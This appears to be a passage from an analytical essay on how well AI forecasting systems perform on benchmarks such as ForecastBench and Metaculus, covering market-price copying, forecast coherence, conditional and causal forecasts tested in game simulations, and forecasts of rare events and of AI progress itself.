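*AI Forecasting in 2026* reports that in autumn 2025 the top five specialised bots beat a simple bot by 5 to 11 points per question on Metaculus' peer score, which measures each forecaster against the others on the same question. Simple bots were improving by about 0.9 points a month as new models came out, so the lead equalled roughly 6 to 12 months of progress. The true lead is probably somewhat smaller, because the five best bots were chosen after the tournament.

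In May 2026, the best simple bot was about 16 peer-score points behind the Pros, which is equivalent to giving the actual outcome about 60% where the Pros give it 70%. If Metaculus' trend line holds, simple bots will pass the Pros around June 2027. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) expects general models such as ChatGPT and Claude to match top forecasters sooner, by the end of 2026. He puts these models about six months behind specialised systems, but doesn't say how he measured the gap.

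On ForecastBench, the best specialised systems beat ordinary models by more than seven points on the Brier Index. Some of that gap is due to search rather than specialisation. Wang and colleagues found that search alone added an average of 3.4 points, although on different questions. The simple bots in Metaculus' own tests are the fairer comparison because they could at least read the news.

### Can a specialised pipeline count as a general system?

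Pipelines such as GreeneiBot2 are much more general than a weather model. They answer questions about elections, car sales and court cases, and the models inside them can also write code or translate a letter. The parts added to the model mostly help it do what good forecasters do, such as search widely and average several estimates. People benefit from instruction too, and we still regard the judgment of the volunteers trained in the superforecasting tournament as their own.

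However, some of the added parts replace the model's judgment. One is recalibration, in which a developer compares a bot's past forecasts with the outcomes and applies a formula to correct its usual overconfidence or underconfidence. *AI Forecasting in 2026* reports that this improved bots' Brier scores by an average of 0.016 on yes-or-no questions, nearly two thirds of the gap between the public and superforecasters in ForecastBench's 2024 round. Of the winners in autumn 2025, 38% also capped their bots' probabilities, for example at 97%. A cap prevents disastrous scores, but it relies on the developer, rather than the model, to recognize that the model's certainty can't be trusted.

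The number of attempts also matters. In the same season, winning bots called language models about 28 times per question, compared with 7 for the others, and 86% of winners combined several forecasts. A system that takes the median forecast from several models is more like a committee than a single forecaster. That is acceptable if the standard tests the whole system, but then the same system must also take the standard's other tests.

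This suggests that an AGI standard should require a system to take the forecasting test in the same configuration as every other test. Otherwise a developer could use Cassi's pipeline for forecasting, a chess program for chess and a separate tutor for mathematics, and claim that the collection was general. A developer could still include forecasting instructions, a calculator or a recalibration formula, as long as the system itself recognised when to use them. A general agent that set up its own searches and averaged its own estimates would get full credit.

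None of the systems at the top of ForecastBench or FutureEval has passed a test of this kind. Their success shows that software can match expert forecasters on these questions, and that general models supply much of the skill. The results of Metaculus' simple bots are more relevant to whether a general system can do it alone, and none of those bots was among the top 20 on the questions they shared with the Pros in spring 2026. But an AGI standard doesn't need to set the bar nearly as high as matching the Pros.

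## Are AI forecasters weighing evidence or repeating the market?

A system that can see a good crowd estimate can score well by repeating it. If a prediction market had put the chance of British growth above 0.6% at 4%, a system that repeated the price would have earned the same score as an economist who reached 4% by working through the monthly figures. ForecastBench allows this on its market questions, since its own Tournament models see the price.

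GPT-4.5, the best model on those questions in October 2025, mostly repeated the market price. Bastani and colleagues found a correlation of 0.994 between its forecasts and the prices in its instructions. It gave the exact price on 26 of 122 questions, and its forecasts differed from the price by a median of half a percentage point. The model had no access to news, so it could hardly have reached such similar numbers by following the same events as the traders. The price it copied was also out of date, typically ten days old by the deadline. A system with search tools could have looked up the current one.

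### The score for copying a price

In August 2026, Dominus worked out what a system would score on ForecastBench's market questions by copying the market price in its instructions. To adjust for difficulty, the Institute takes a forecaster's Brier score, subtracts the score of the market price on the day forecasts were due, and adds back the average market score for all such questions, which was 0.0769 in August. Submitting the due-date price would therefore give an adjusted score of 0.0769, or 72.3 on the Brier Index. The price in the instructions is older, and its Brier score was worse by 0.0076, so copying it would give 0.0845, or 70.93.

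| Forecaster or strategy | Brier Index on market questions |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own models, without the price | 51.5 |
| ForecastBench's own models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Copying the price in the instructions | 70.9 |
| Copying the price on the due date | 72.3 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi | 76.6 |

The first two rows come from an experiment in which the Institute ran the same models on the same questions with and without the market price. Without the price, they did little better than someone who always says 50%. With it, they improved in 29 of 30 runs but still scored below 70.9, the score for repeating the price unchanged. Their changes to the price therefore made the forecasts less accurate on average.

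Dominus then tested each of 527 entries against the market. After correcting for the number of tests, he found that 442 did significantly worse and none did significantly better.

The correction matters because some entries will look good by luck. On a simpler test, 437 entries were clearly worse than the market, which left 90 that might have been as good. If none of those 90 were better, about two should appear significantly better by chance, and two did, Cassi and the superforecasters. Dominus's method is designed so that, on average, no more than 5% of the entries it selects are flukes. With 527 tests, a single outstanding entry would need a p-value below about 0.0001 to qualify. Cassi's was 0.004 and the superforecasters' was 0.017.

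He argues that it is fair to read these two p-values without the correction, because other people had singled out both forecasters before he ran his tests. This is more convincing for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark from the start. The Forecasting Research Institute drew attention to Cassi because it had come top on market questions, and much of the evidence in its favour comes from those same results. The data aren't enough to show whether either forecaster is better than the market.

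Dominus describes the 442 entries as losing to the price they were shown, but the adjusted score compares them with the price on the due date, which was newer and more accurate. A system that copied the price it was shown would average 0.0076 worse than the due-date price, and with enough questions it could be one of the 442. Comparing entries directly with that system's score is fairer, although it ignores chance. By that comparison, 204 of the 273 entries on the leaderboard did no better than copying the price.

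The copying score also changes over time. The due-date version fell from 76.3 in April to 72.3 by August because the pool of resolved questions had become harder for the market to predict. The superforecasters' score fell from 80.3 to 75.6 over the same months, although their average advantage over the market hadn't changed. A copying score is therefore useful only when compared with results from the same date.

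### When a close match isn't copying

Forecasts that resemble the market price may just be good forecasts. About half of ForecastBench's market questions have a price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%. Anyone who follows the news will make a forecast close to the price on these questions, so the correlation over the whole set will be high whether or not the forecaster has seen the prices.

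There is direct evidence of this from a live test in August 2025. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, describe a system built at the investment firm Bridgewater. Several copies of a model research a question separately, another model looks for points on which they disagree and runs more searches to settle them, and a recalibration formula then moves the result away from 50%. They ran the system on 1,750 questions that were still open, withheld the prices and blocked the main prediction-market sites. The average squared gap between its forecasts and the market price was 0.091 without search and 0.052 with it. Reading the news had moved the system towards a price it couldn't see. (Some of the articles may have quoted betting odds, so the separation wasn't perfect.)

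The superforecasters also had the market price for all 90 market questions in their set. Dominus quotes one who wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." Another moved their forecast towards that of a more confident crowd. Copying the price therefore can't explain away Cassi's match with the superforecasters, since both could have done it and both scored well above the copying score. Copying does explain much of what weaker models achieved on the same questions.

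### A test on interest-rate decisions

The Financial Times compared an AI forecasting system, the market and superforecasters on the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions from November 2024 onwards. According to Good Judgment, this was a backtest with controls on what the system could know, and the AI only matched the market. The system's explanations suggest that this was because it drew on market forecasts. Its explanation for the April 2026 meeting included the phrase "relied heavily on market-based trackers", and the one before the September 2025 meeting listed Polymarket and a tool based on futures prices as starting points. The newspaper concluded that the system couldn't yet identify where the market was wrong.

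Superforecasters have apparently outperformed futures markets at predicting the Fed's decisions. Good Judgment's *Alternative data* reports a Financial Times finding that they were 30% more accurate on decisions in 2024 and 2025. Before the September 2025 rate cut, they gave it a 100% probability, while the market's probability was in the low 90s and the AI's dipped below 90%.

This is weak evidence for a general conclusion. The Fed has eight scheduled meetings a year, so a test that began in November 2024 and appeared in July 2026 could have covered only about 14 decisions. The September example is even weaker evidence, because a 92% forecast adds only 0.0064 to the Brier score when the event happens, and a forecaster who says 100% for events that aren't certain will eventually be wrong and take a large penalty.

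A better example is the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank in 2023. Futures prices shifted sharply, implying that the Fed would stop raising rates. Superforecasters barely changed their forecasts because the Fed had given no such signal, and they were right. Good Judgment, which sells their forecasts, says that an AI anchored to market trackers is structurally unable to resist such a shift. That would be true of a system that only copied the market, but one that also read the Fed's statements could give the price less weight. Examiners can test whether a system would do this.

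### Adding to a price without beating it

A forecaster can be less accurate than the market and still provide information that the market price doesn't reflect. Suppose an event has a true chance of 50%, the market price implies 60% and a system forecasts 35%. The market's error adds 0.01 to its expected Brier score and the system's adds 0.0225, so the system is less accurate. But the average of the two forecasts is 47.5%, which adds less than 0.001. A system that copied the market's 60% would score better than the one that forecast 35%, but averaging it with the market would leave the forecast unchanged.

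The AIA Forecaster improved on the market's forecasts when the two were combined. Alur and colleagues tested it on 322 markets in politics, economics and technology, each with at least 5,000 contracts traded. They asked about each market on five dates, which made 1,610 questions. The system's Brier score was 0.126, worse than the market's 0.111, but a weighted average of the two forecasts scored 0.106. The best weights were about one third for the system and two thirds for the market. The system's weight was uncertain, with a 95% interval of 12% to 47%, but clearly above zero. The evidence is somewhat weaker than it would be from 1,610 independent questions, because the five forecasts for each market share one outcome.

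A smaller experiment separates the effects of search and price, using 76 of ForecastBench's market questions.

| What the model could use | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Neither search nor the price | 0.116 |
| The price | 0.103 |
| Search | 0.085 |
| Search and the price | 0.075 |
| No model, only the price itself | 0.096 |

The model given only the market price was less accurate than the price itself. The model given only search was more accurate than the price, which copying can't explain. However, these were past events, and a few leaked outcomes could affect the result in such a small set. In the live test, on 64 markets that had closed, the system scored 0.100 without prices and the market scored 0.111, a difference that could easily be chance.

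Most language models add far less. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), from the forecasting developer Vaticinus Research, covers about 371,000 forecasts from 25 rounds of ForecastBench. For each model, the researchers fitted one formula that predicted outcomes from the market price alone and one that also used the model's forecast. Including the forecast improved the logarithmic score by about 0.001 on average, enough to raise the probability given to the actual outcome from 60% to about 60.1%. The average improvement didn't grow between 2024 and 2026, although the models became much more capable.

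For individual superforecasters, the average improvement was about 0.09, which would raise 60% to nearly 66%. That figure comes from a single round, and most of them answered too few questions to check the formulas on fresh data. When both groups were scored on the same 56 questions, the gap between them was 0.087, with a 95% interval from 0.004 to 0.177. People probably added more than the models, but how much more is very uncertain.

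These results are reasonably consistent if the useful information comes from research. The large study mostly tested plain models, while the AIA Forecaster searched extensively. In the Vaticinus study, outside systems with search and other tools added about 0.004 on average, but nearly all of that came from one good round.

*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) compared four search-based systems with a baseline that used no AI and submitted the market price on market questions and a base rate on dataset questions. All four systems had access to the market price. Murphy's own system, which keeps a written summary of the evidence and revises a probability as it searches, scored 2.3 points above the baseline on 200 market questions. Grok scored 1.9 points below it and a system called Foresight scored 0.6 below, on 100 questions each. None of these differences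 was significant. Murphy's system was the only one to beat the baseline significantly overall, by 3.4 points, but most of that gain came from the dataset questions, where there was no price to copy. It also had the advantage of being backtested, while the others forecast live.

### When should a forecaster defer to a crowd?

Using a market price is often good judgment. An economist who ignored the futures market when forecasting interest rates would usually do worse, and a forecaster with nothing to add should repeat the crowd's forecast. It is harder to recognise when that forecast is out of date, comes from a handful of small trades or is for a slightly different question.

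A small change in a question's wording can greatly change the correct probability. With the bell curve used earlier for British growth, the chance of a published figure above 0.6% was 4%, but the chance of 0.6% or more was about 11%. If a system was asked the first question but copied the price from a market on the second, its forecast would be nearly three times the correct probability.

Even in a busy market, prices can't reflect all available information. *ForesightFlow* (2026) cites a 1980 argument for this by the economists Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz. Research costs money, and if prices already reflected everything it could uncover, nobody could earn that money back by trading, so nobody would do the research. Prices therefore have to stay wrong by enough to reward the people who correct them. A forecaster that copies the market price relies on those people, and if everyone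 in the market were copying, new information would have no way to reach the price.

A model's instructions can affect how it treats a price. *Forecasting Future Language* (2026) studied markets on whether companies would use particular words in investor calls. Models were better calibrated when they treated the price as a baseline to evaluate, especially where the price was far from 0% and 100%. Combining their forecasts with the price improved the predictions further. These markets are unusual, but the results suggest that a model can see a price and still weigh the evidence.

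Examiners could test how much a system or a person defers to the market by giving them the same question with different market prices, each accurately labelled. One price might be an hour old and come from a busy market, another might be ten days old, and a third might rest on two small trades. A good forecaster would stay close to the first price and be more willing to depart from the others.

### Keeping copying out of the verdict

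The simplest remedy is to withhold market prices from both the system and the people it is compared with, and to block market sites, as in the tests of the AIA Forecaster. Blocking sites doesn't remove odds quoted in news reports, so a test should also include questions that no market covers. Those are closer to the questions faced by the parent with a feverish child or the manager with a doubtful supplier, who have no price to look up. Alur and colleagues warn that a score earned with access to prices may not carry over to such cases.

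Where a test does show prices, its organisers should publish the copying score next to the results, as Dominus recommends. This takes almost no extra work, since ForecastBench already calculates the market's Brier score. But it wouldn't change the ranking. If two systems score 0.10 and 0.12 on the same questions and the price scores 0.09, they are 0.01 and 0.03 behind the price. The first may still have copied the price almost exactly, while the second may have researched the questions independently and found useful information.

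To tell whether an AI forecaster is weighing evidence or repeating the market, we need to measure how much it improves the market's forecast when the two are combined. For a single system, this measure is still very noisy. The Vaticinus researchers split each round's questions in half and ranked the models on both halves. The average correlation between the two rankings was 0.87 when models were ranked by Brier score, but only 0.09 when they were ranked by added information. More questions would help, especially ones where the market is undecided, because a forecaster can add little when the market price is already 99%.

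Requiring a system to improve on the market's forecasts, even if the requirement were stated precisely, would be too strict as a minimum for an AGI standard. Most adults couldn't improve on a busy market, and many professional investors struggle to. The requirement would suit a claim that a system has expert judgment. To compare a system with ordinary adults, it is enough to use questions for which neither can see a market price.

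## Does the skill extend beyond short yes-or-no questions?

Nearly all the scores so far come from questions with two possible answers, a deadline weeks or months away and wording that somebody else chose. The proposed requirement is broader. A system must judge the plausible outcomes, which someone has to think of first. People also use forecasts to choose between actions and to prepare for events that may be decades away or never happen.

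### Naming the outcomes

*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) asked who would be confirmed as prime minister of Ukraine by 17 July 2025. A model had to produce the name Yulia Svyrydenko before it could give her a probability. A yes-or-no question about whether she would become prime minister would have supplied her name, which was the hardest part of the answer.

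Each model gives one answer and the probability q that it is right. A correct answer scores 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one scores −q². Naming Svyrydenko at 60% would have scored 0.84, and naming somebody else at 60% would have scored −0.36. If the named answer has a probability p of being right, the expected score is 2pq − q². This reaches its maximum of p² when q equals p, so the best strategy is to name the most likely answer and give its true probability. A second language model judges whether two answers mean the same thing, such as "Geoffrey Hinton" and "Geoffrey Everest Hinton".

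Under this formula, a model gains little by attempting hard questions. If its best guess has a 10% chance of being correct, giving that guess scores 0.01 on average, while declining to guess scores 0. When Chandak and colleagues trained a model on this score alone, it answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40% of the time. The share fell to about 4% when they added a separate reward for correct answers. Examiners should therefore publish the percentage of correct answers next to the score.

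Chandak and colleagues trained a small model on about 50,000 questions generated from news articles. On the final test of 302 questions about events between May and August 2025, it scored better than GPT-OSS-120B, which is 15 times its size. All these models are old by the standards of late 2026, so the result is better evidence that developers can train this skill than of how skilled the best systems are.

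A single guess doesn't show whether a system considered other outcomes. FutureSim is closer to the proposed requirement because it allowed up to five answers, with a probability for each. The questions in both tests still reveal a good deal, because they come from news reports of what happened. Anyone who reads the question about Ukraine learns that the country is about to confirm a new prime minister, which a real forecaster would have had to notice without being told.

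A plausible outcome can also be a number, such as the growth figures in the British example. *LEAP* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that handles numbers as well as lists of options. A language model separately estimates what each piece of evidence implies, and a formula then combines these estimates with a base rate. The method keeps only one item from each source, which would stop it from counting a survey again when a central bank quotes it. On most measures, the method did better than the same model reading the same evidence all at once.

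An AGI standard could include questions of both kinds now. They need more checking than yes-or-no questions, since someone has to confirm that the wording doesn't reveal the answer. Chandak and colleagues had to edit more than 40% of the training questions they selected because those questions contained the answer.

### Forecasts that fit together

In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked models how likely a stock's next daily return was to be within various ranges. One set of answers gave 40% to a moderate fall, 38.33% to a moderate rise and 81.67% to one or the other. The first two add up to 78.33%, so the three answers can't all be right.

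Someone who could bet at these odds would make money whatever happened. They would buy two tickets for a total of 78.33p, one paying £1 after a moderate fall and the other paying £1 after a moderate rise. They would also sell one ticket for 81.67p that pays £1 in either case.

| Next day's return | Received on tickets bought | Paid on ticket sold | Profit, including ticket prices |
|---|---|---|---|
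| Moderate fall | £1 | £1 | 3.34p |
| Moderate rise | £1 | £1 | 3.34p |
| Anything else | 0 | 0 | 3.34p |

A set of bets like this is called a Dutch book. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that a Dutch book exists if and only if a set of forecasts breaks the laws of probability. The guaranteed profit therefore measures how incoherent the forecasts are, and an examiner can calculate it without waiting for any outcome.

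Andrews and Sarkar tested 15 models on 100 combinations of a stock and a date. The average guaranteed profit per £1 staked ranged from 0.2p against GPT-OSS-120B to 20p against Mistral Small 3.2. The models' Brier scores varied much less, from 0.197 to 0.216, although the more coherent models tended to be more accurate. Adding irrelevant details to the instructions could make a model's forecasts ten times as incoherent.

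*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) had already found a link between accuracy and how well forecasters follow ten consistency rules. One rule is that the probability of A, multiplied by the probability of B if A happens, must equal the probability of both. Across the forecasters tested, results on some rules, including ones about conditional probabilities, had a correlation above 0.9 with accuracy, but other rules were barely informative. The paper also introduced 3,000 consistency checks that examiners can score today, even though the questions they use resolve in 2028.

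But coherent forecasts can still be inaccurate, and making them more coherent doesn't necessarily help. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted forecasts to satisfy particular coherence rules, the forecasts didn't follow the other rules any better and were no more accurate.

In August 2026, de Neufville wrote that AI forecasting agents now understand that probabilities add up to 100%. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) gives reason to doubt that they apply this reliably. The researchers gave GPT-5.1 a search tool and asked it ForecastBench questions and related ones, each separately. The sum of its probabilities for an event and its opposite typically differed from 100% by about 22 percentage points. Newer models may do better.

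Yuan and colleagues then trained a smaller model to read the forecasts on related questions together, along with the reasoning behind them, and revise the forecasts. The table compares this with other remedies.

| Remedy | Change in Brier score (negative is better) | Change in errors from totals that miss 100% |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model that reads the reasoning | −9.3% | −86% |
| Averaging ten runs | −6.6% | −42% |
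| Moving the forecasts to a coherent set by formula | −2.8% | −100% |
| Asking an untrained model to reconcile them | +4.0% | −100% |

The last remedy made the forecasts perfectly coherent but less accurate. Without the written reasoning, the trained model's improvement in Brier score fell from 9.3% to 2.7%. Incoherence seems most useful as a sign that some of the reasoning is wrong, and correcting only the numbers does not fix that reasoning.

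Coherence is the easiest of these extensions for a standard to test now. Examiners should ask the related questions in separate sessions, because a system that sees them together can make its answers consistent. They should also give the questions to people, who often break the same rules, as the students did in the Linda problem.

### If one thing happens, how likely is another?

A conditional forecast is the probability of one event if another happens, such as the probability of a stock market crash if the Democrats win the next election. It equals the probability that both happen divided by the probability of the condition. If the Democrats have a 60% chance of winning, and the chance that they win and the market crashes is 12%, the conditional forecast is 12/60, or 20%.

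*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, recommends building forecasts around conditional questions, because an official who is told that an event has a 20% chance learns little about whether a particular policy would change that chance.

Conditional questions are harder to score because a forecast counts only if its condition comes true. There is little evidence on how well AI systems answer them. Alexander reports, without giving figures, that the Forecasting Research Institute tested this around late 2025 and found that the AI systems of the time did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, apparently because they didn't entirely understand the concept. The researchers he spoke to in November 2026 expected gradual improvement. They thought AI systems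 were still worse than top superforecasters at conditional forecasts, and wouldn't guess how the systems compared with an average smart person.

The Institute has also found a way to score conditional forecasts without waiting for the condition. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) uses Freeciv, a free strategy game modelled on *Civilization*, in which computer-controlled civilisations build cities, trade and fight. The researchers stop a game at turn 60, give forecasters a written report on it and ask them what will happen later. An examiner can continue the saved game as many times as they like, which is impossible with real events.

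In a larger study in November, also titled *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) continued each of eight games 1,000 times with different random events. If a civilisation builds a certain wonder in 300 of the continuations, the true probability is 30%, so a forecast of 50% is off by 20 percentage points. For a conditional question, they counted only the continuations in which the condition holds.

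Each of 24 models made a forecast, learned one true fact about the later game and forecast again. When the fact should have moved the probability by more than five points, the models moved in the right direction about nine times out of ten. But they often moved by the wrong amount, and on average the new forecasts were no better than the old ones. The average squared error was 0.119, and no model beat a baseline that ignored the fact and used the average from other games, which had an error of 0.064.

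These numbers reflect poor starting forecasts more than poor conditional reasoning. Someone who knew the true starting probability and ignored the new fact would have had an error of only 0.015. The comparison also put the models at a disadvantage because the baseline used the results of other games, which the models never saw, and Lee and colleagues ran most models at their lowest reasoning setting.

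A standard could now include conditional questions about real events, if examiners write enough of them to allow for conditions that never come true. It is too early to say what score would count as human level, because the Institute hasn't yet published a comparison with people.

### Why a conditional isn't a cause

Even a perfect conditional forecast can mislead someone who wants to know what an action would do. Alexander imagines asking in 2025 whether the economy is more likely to be bad in 2027 if the Democrats win in 2026. A bad economy in 2026 could help the Democrats win and also last into 2027. Suppose the election result has no effect on the economy, and the probabilities are as follows.

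| Economy in 2026 | Chance | Chance that Democrats win | Chance of a bad economy in 2027, whoever wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 50% | 80% | 70% |
| Good | 50% | 40% | 20% |

The Democrats win 60% of the time, and in 32% of all cases they win and the economy is bad in 2027, so the correct forecast of a bad economy given a Democratic win is 32/60, or 53%. Given a Republican win, it is 13/40, or about 33%. If something unrelated to the economy had decided the election, the chance of a bad economy in 2027 would be 45% under either party, so a voter would be wrong to conclude from these forecasts that the Democrats would harm the economy.

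The false effect disappears once the forecaster compares elections held in the same economic conditions. Alexander suggests that AI systems could do this on a large scale. Ten yes-or-no factors have 1,024 combinations, which is too many for a person to forecast, but a machine could do it. At least one company tries something similar, he says, but nobody has studied how well it works. The method would fail if the forecaster left out an important common cause.

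Companies already offer causal forecasts. FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios* directs customers to a separate tool when they control the condition, such as which supplier to choose. But nobody can check such a forecast against events, because the customer chooses only one supplier.

An examiner can check it in Freeciv. Lee, Merrill and Karger copied a saved game, changed one thing and let the game continue. In one pilot they switched a civilisation's government to a republic, and in another they added 500 gold to its treasury. The original and the copy were identical up to the change, so if each is continued enough times, any lasting difference between them must come from the change. According to the November paper, the American intelligence research agency IARPA proposed much the same test in 2017, with human forecasters reading reports on games of *Civilization*.

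The pilots were small demonstrations. For the larger causal test, Lee and colleagues used Starsim, a program that simulates epidemics. Models read a report on an outbreak among 5,000 simulated people and forecast new infections up to day 40 or day 60. They then repeated the forecast assuming that 25%, 50% or 90% of the population received a vaccine on day 21. All 23 models in the main comparison beat a baseline that ignored the vaccine, and more capable models generally did better. Without a vaccine, though, only 7 of 24 models beat a textbook formula that used only the information in the report.

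Starsim tests whether a model can work out the effect of an action, but not whether it can avoid the voter's mistake. The examiner imposes the vaccine, so there is no common cause to mislead the model. A better test would ask both what happens in games where a civilisation becomes a republic by itself and what happens when the examiners make it one. A forecaster who gave the same answer to both questions would often be wrong, since civilisations that change government may already be richer or in trouble.

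A standard could use simulations like these to test causal forecasting now, though only as a supplement. *CivWorldBench* (2026), another test based on Freeciv, warns that good results don't validate policy recommendations for human societies.

*SocietyBench* (Wang, Bian and colleagues, 2026) also describes its test as "counterfactual", but in a different sense. It disguises five real events, including the dispute over banning TikTok in the United States and Donald Trump's tariffs, by changing the names and shifting the dates by up to 180 days. A model sees a timeline up to some point and forecasts the rest. The disguise makes it harder for the model to recall the outcome from training, but the course of events is unchanged, so the test doesn't measure causal forecasting.

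SocietyBench adds questions about when something will happen. GPT-5.5 did best, with an overall score of 75 out of 100, and the other five models scored between 63 and 71. Always answering 50%, or always guessing the middle of the possible period, scores about 50. Skill at probabilities and at dates didn't always go together, since Gemini 3.5 Flash was better at probabilities and Claude Opus 4.8 was better at dates. The probability score uses the absolute gap between forecast and outcome, which rewards exaggerated confidence, but the models ranked in the same order under the Brier score. The benchmark covers only five events, which is too few to support a general claim.

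### Distant and rare events

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), experts see a 0.3% chance of a catastrophe linked to AI by 2030, rising to 2% by mid-century. An examiner can't tell from the outcome whether 0.3% was a better forecast than 3%. If there is no catastrophe, both forecasts will have Brier scores below 0.001. Examiners would need about 333 independent questions, each with a true chance of 0.3%, to expect one event to happen.

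The Institute now publishes AI forecasts of such risks anyway. *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) describes its dashboard, which combines weekly forecasts from several leading models that do their own research. It also includes forecasts of how the risks would change if AI advanced faster or slower than expected. The Institute justifies this partly by the models' results on ForecastBench, but those results come from events that are neither rare nor catastrophic.

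Lee and colleagues' own simulations give reason for caution. They ran 15 cities in Micropolis, an open version of the game *SimCity*, and asked 24 models to forecast events such as disasters. In 940 of the questions, the event had a true chance of 5% or less, and 1.5% on average. Each model's average forecast on these questions was between 5% and 30%, and none did better than someone who answered 5% every time.

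Part of this overestimation comes from how the researchers chose the questions. Someone who can't tell a 2% event from a 20% event may sensibly give both about 10%, but their estimates will look too high on any set that contains only the 2% events. The average from other cities is a fairer comparison, and 16 of the 24 models beat it. More capable models also overestimated less.

Over longer horizons, the models made a different error by setting their upper estimates too low. Lee and colleagues asked them for a level that a quantity in Freeciv had only a 25% chance of exceeding 150 turns later, but the quantity exceeded that level 56% of the time. In real data on American measles outbreaks between 1928 and 1962, cases exceeded the level 82% of the time at 20 weeks. Finding the same error in a game and in real epidemics makes it more plausible that simulations can reveal genuine faults, but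 it doesn't show that a model that does well in the game would forecast nuclear war or the climate in 2050 well.

Another approach is to look for earlier signs. The Forecasting Research Institute has asked experts to build "conditional trees" about AI risk, which aim to identify earlier events that would be informative about the distant outcome. Examiners could score forecasts of those events, but they would still have to trust the experts' view of how the events bear on the outcome. For now, a standard can test forecasts of rare and distant events only indirectly, by using simulations, checking coherence and examining the base rates a system uses.

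### Forecasting AI itself

Alexander writes that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated progress in AI every year. In summer 2026, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem that year. These are seven famous mathematical problems, each with a million-dollar prize, and six were still unsolved. By November, Alexander counted that forecast among the failures.

An event forecast at 5% should happen one time in twenty, so a single miss proves little. The direction of the misses is stronger evidence, but someone who collects failed forecasts will find many. Alexander notes that some experts don't think there is a problem.

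Bastani and colleagues recall a podcast in which the statistician Nate Silver expected AI to take 10 to 15 years to match top human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected one or two. Nine months after they wrote this, the Institute reported that AI had probably matched top forecasters on ForecastBench. Bastani and colleagues' own estimate, made by extending the trend in scores, was four months too late.

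Other trends have also been a good guide. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviews the older predictions in *What 2026 Looks Like*. Most of the technical ones came true, including that chatbots would develop into agents, while most of the political and cultural ones didn't. This is a single, unusually successful example, but it suggests that forecasters who take trends seriously don't have to underestimate AI.

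Forecasts of AGI are much harder to judge, partly because nobody can settle who was right about its date without first agreeing on a standard for it. Sarma and colleagues report that between surveys in 2022 and 2023, researchers' median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, and their median date for the full automation of labour moved 48 years earlier, to 2116. Surprising news should change a forecast, so one large revision isn't necessarily a sign of error. But if forecasters can tell that their next revision will probably be in the same direction, they should already have moved their forecast that way.

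A standard could already include questions about AI progress, such as test scores and product releases, that resolve within months. But one breakthrough can settle many of these questions at once, and a developer may know about unreleased models that the human forecasters don't know about. A system could also match those forecasters by underestimating AI as badly as they do, so on this subject examiners should compare systems with a simple extension of past trends as well as with people.
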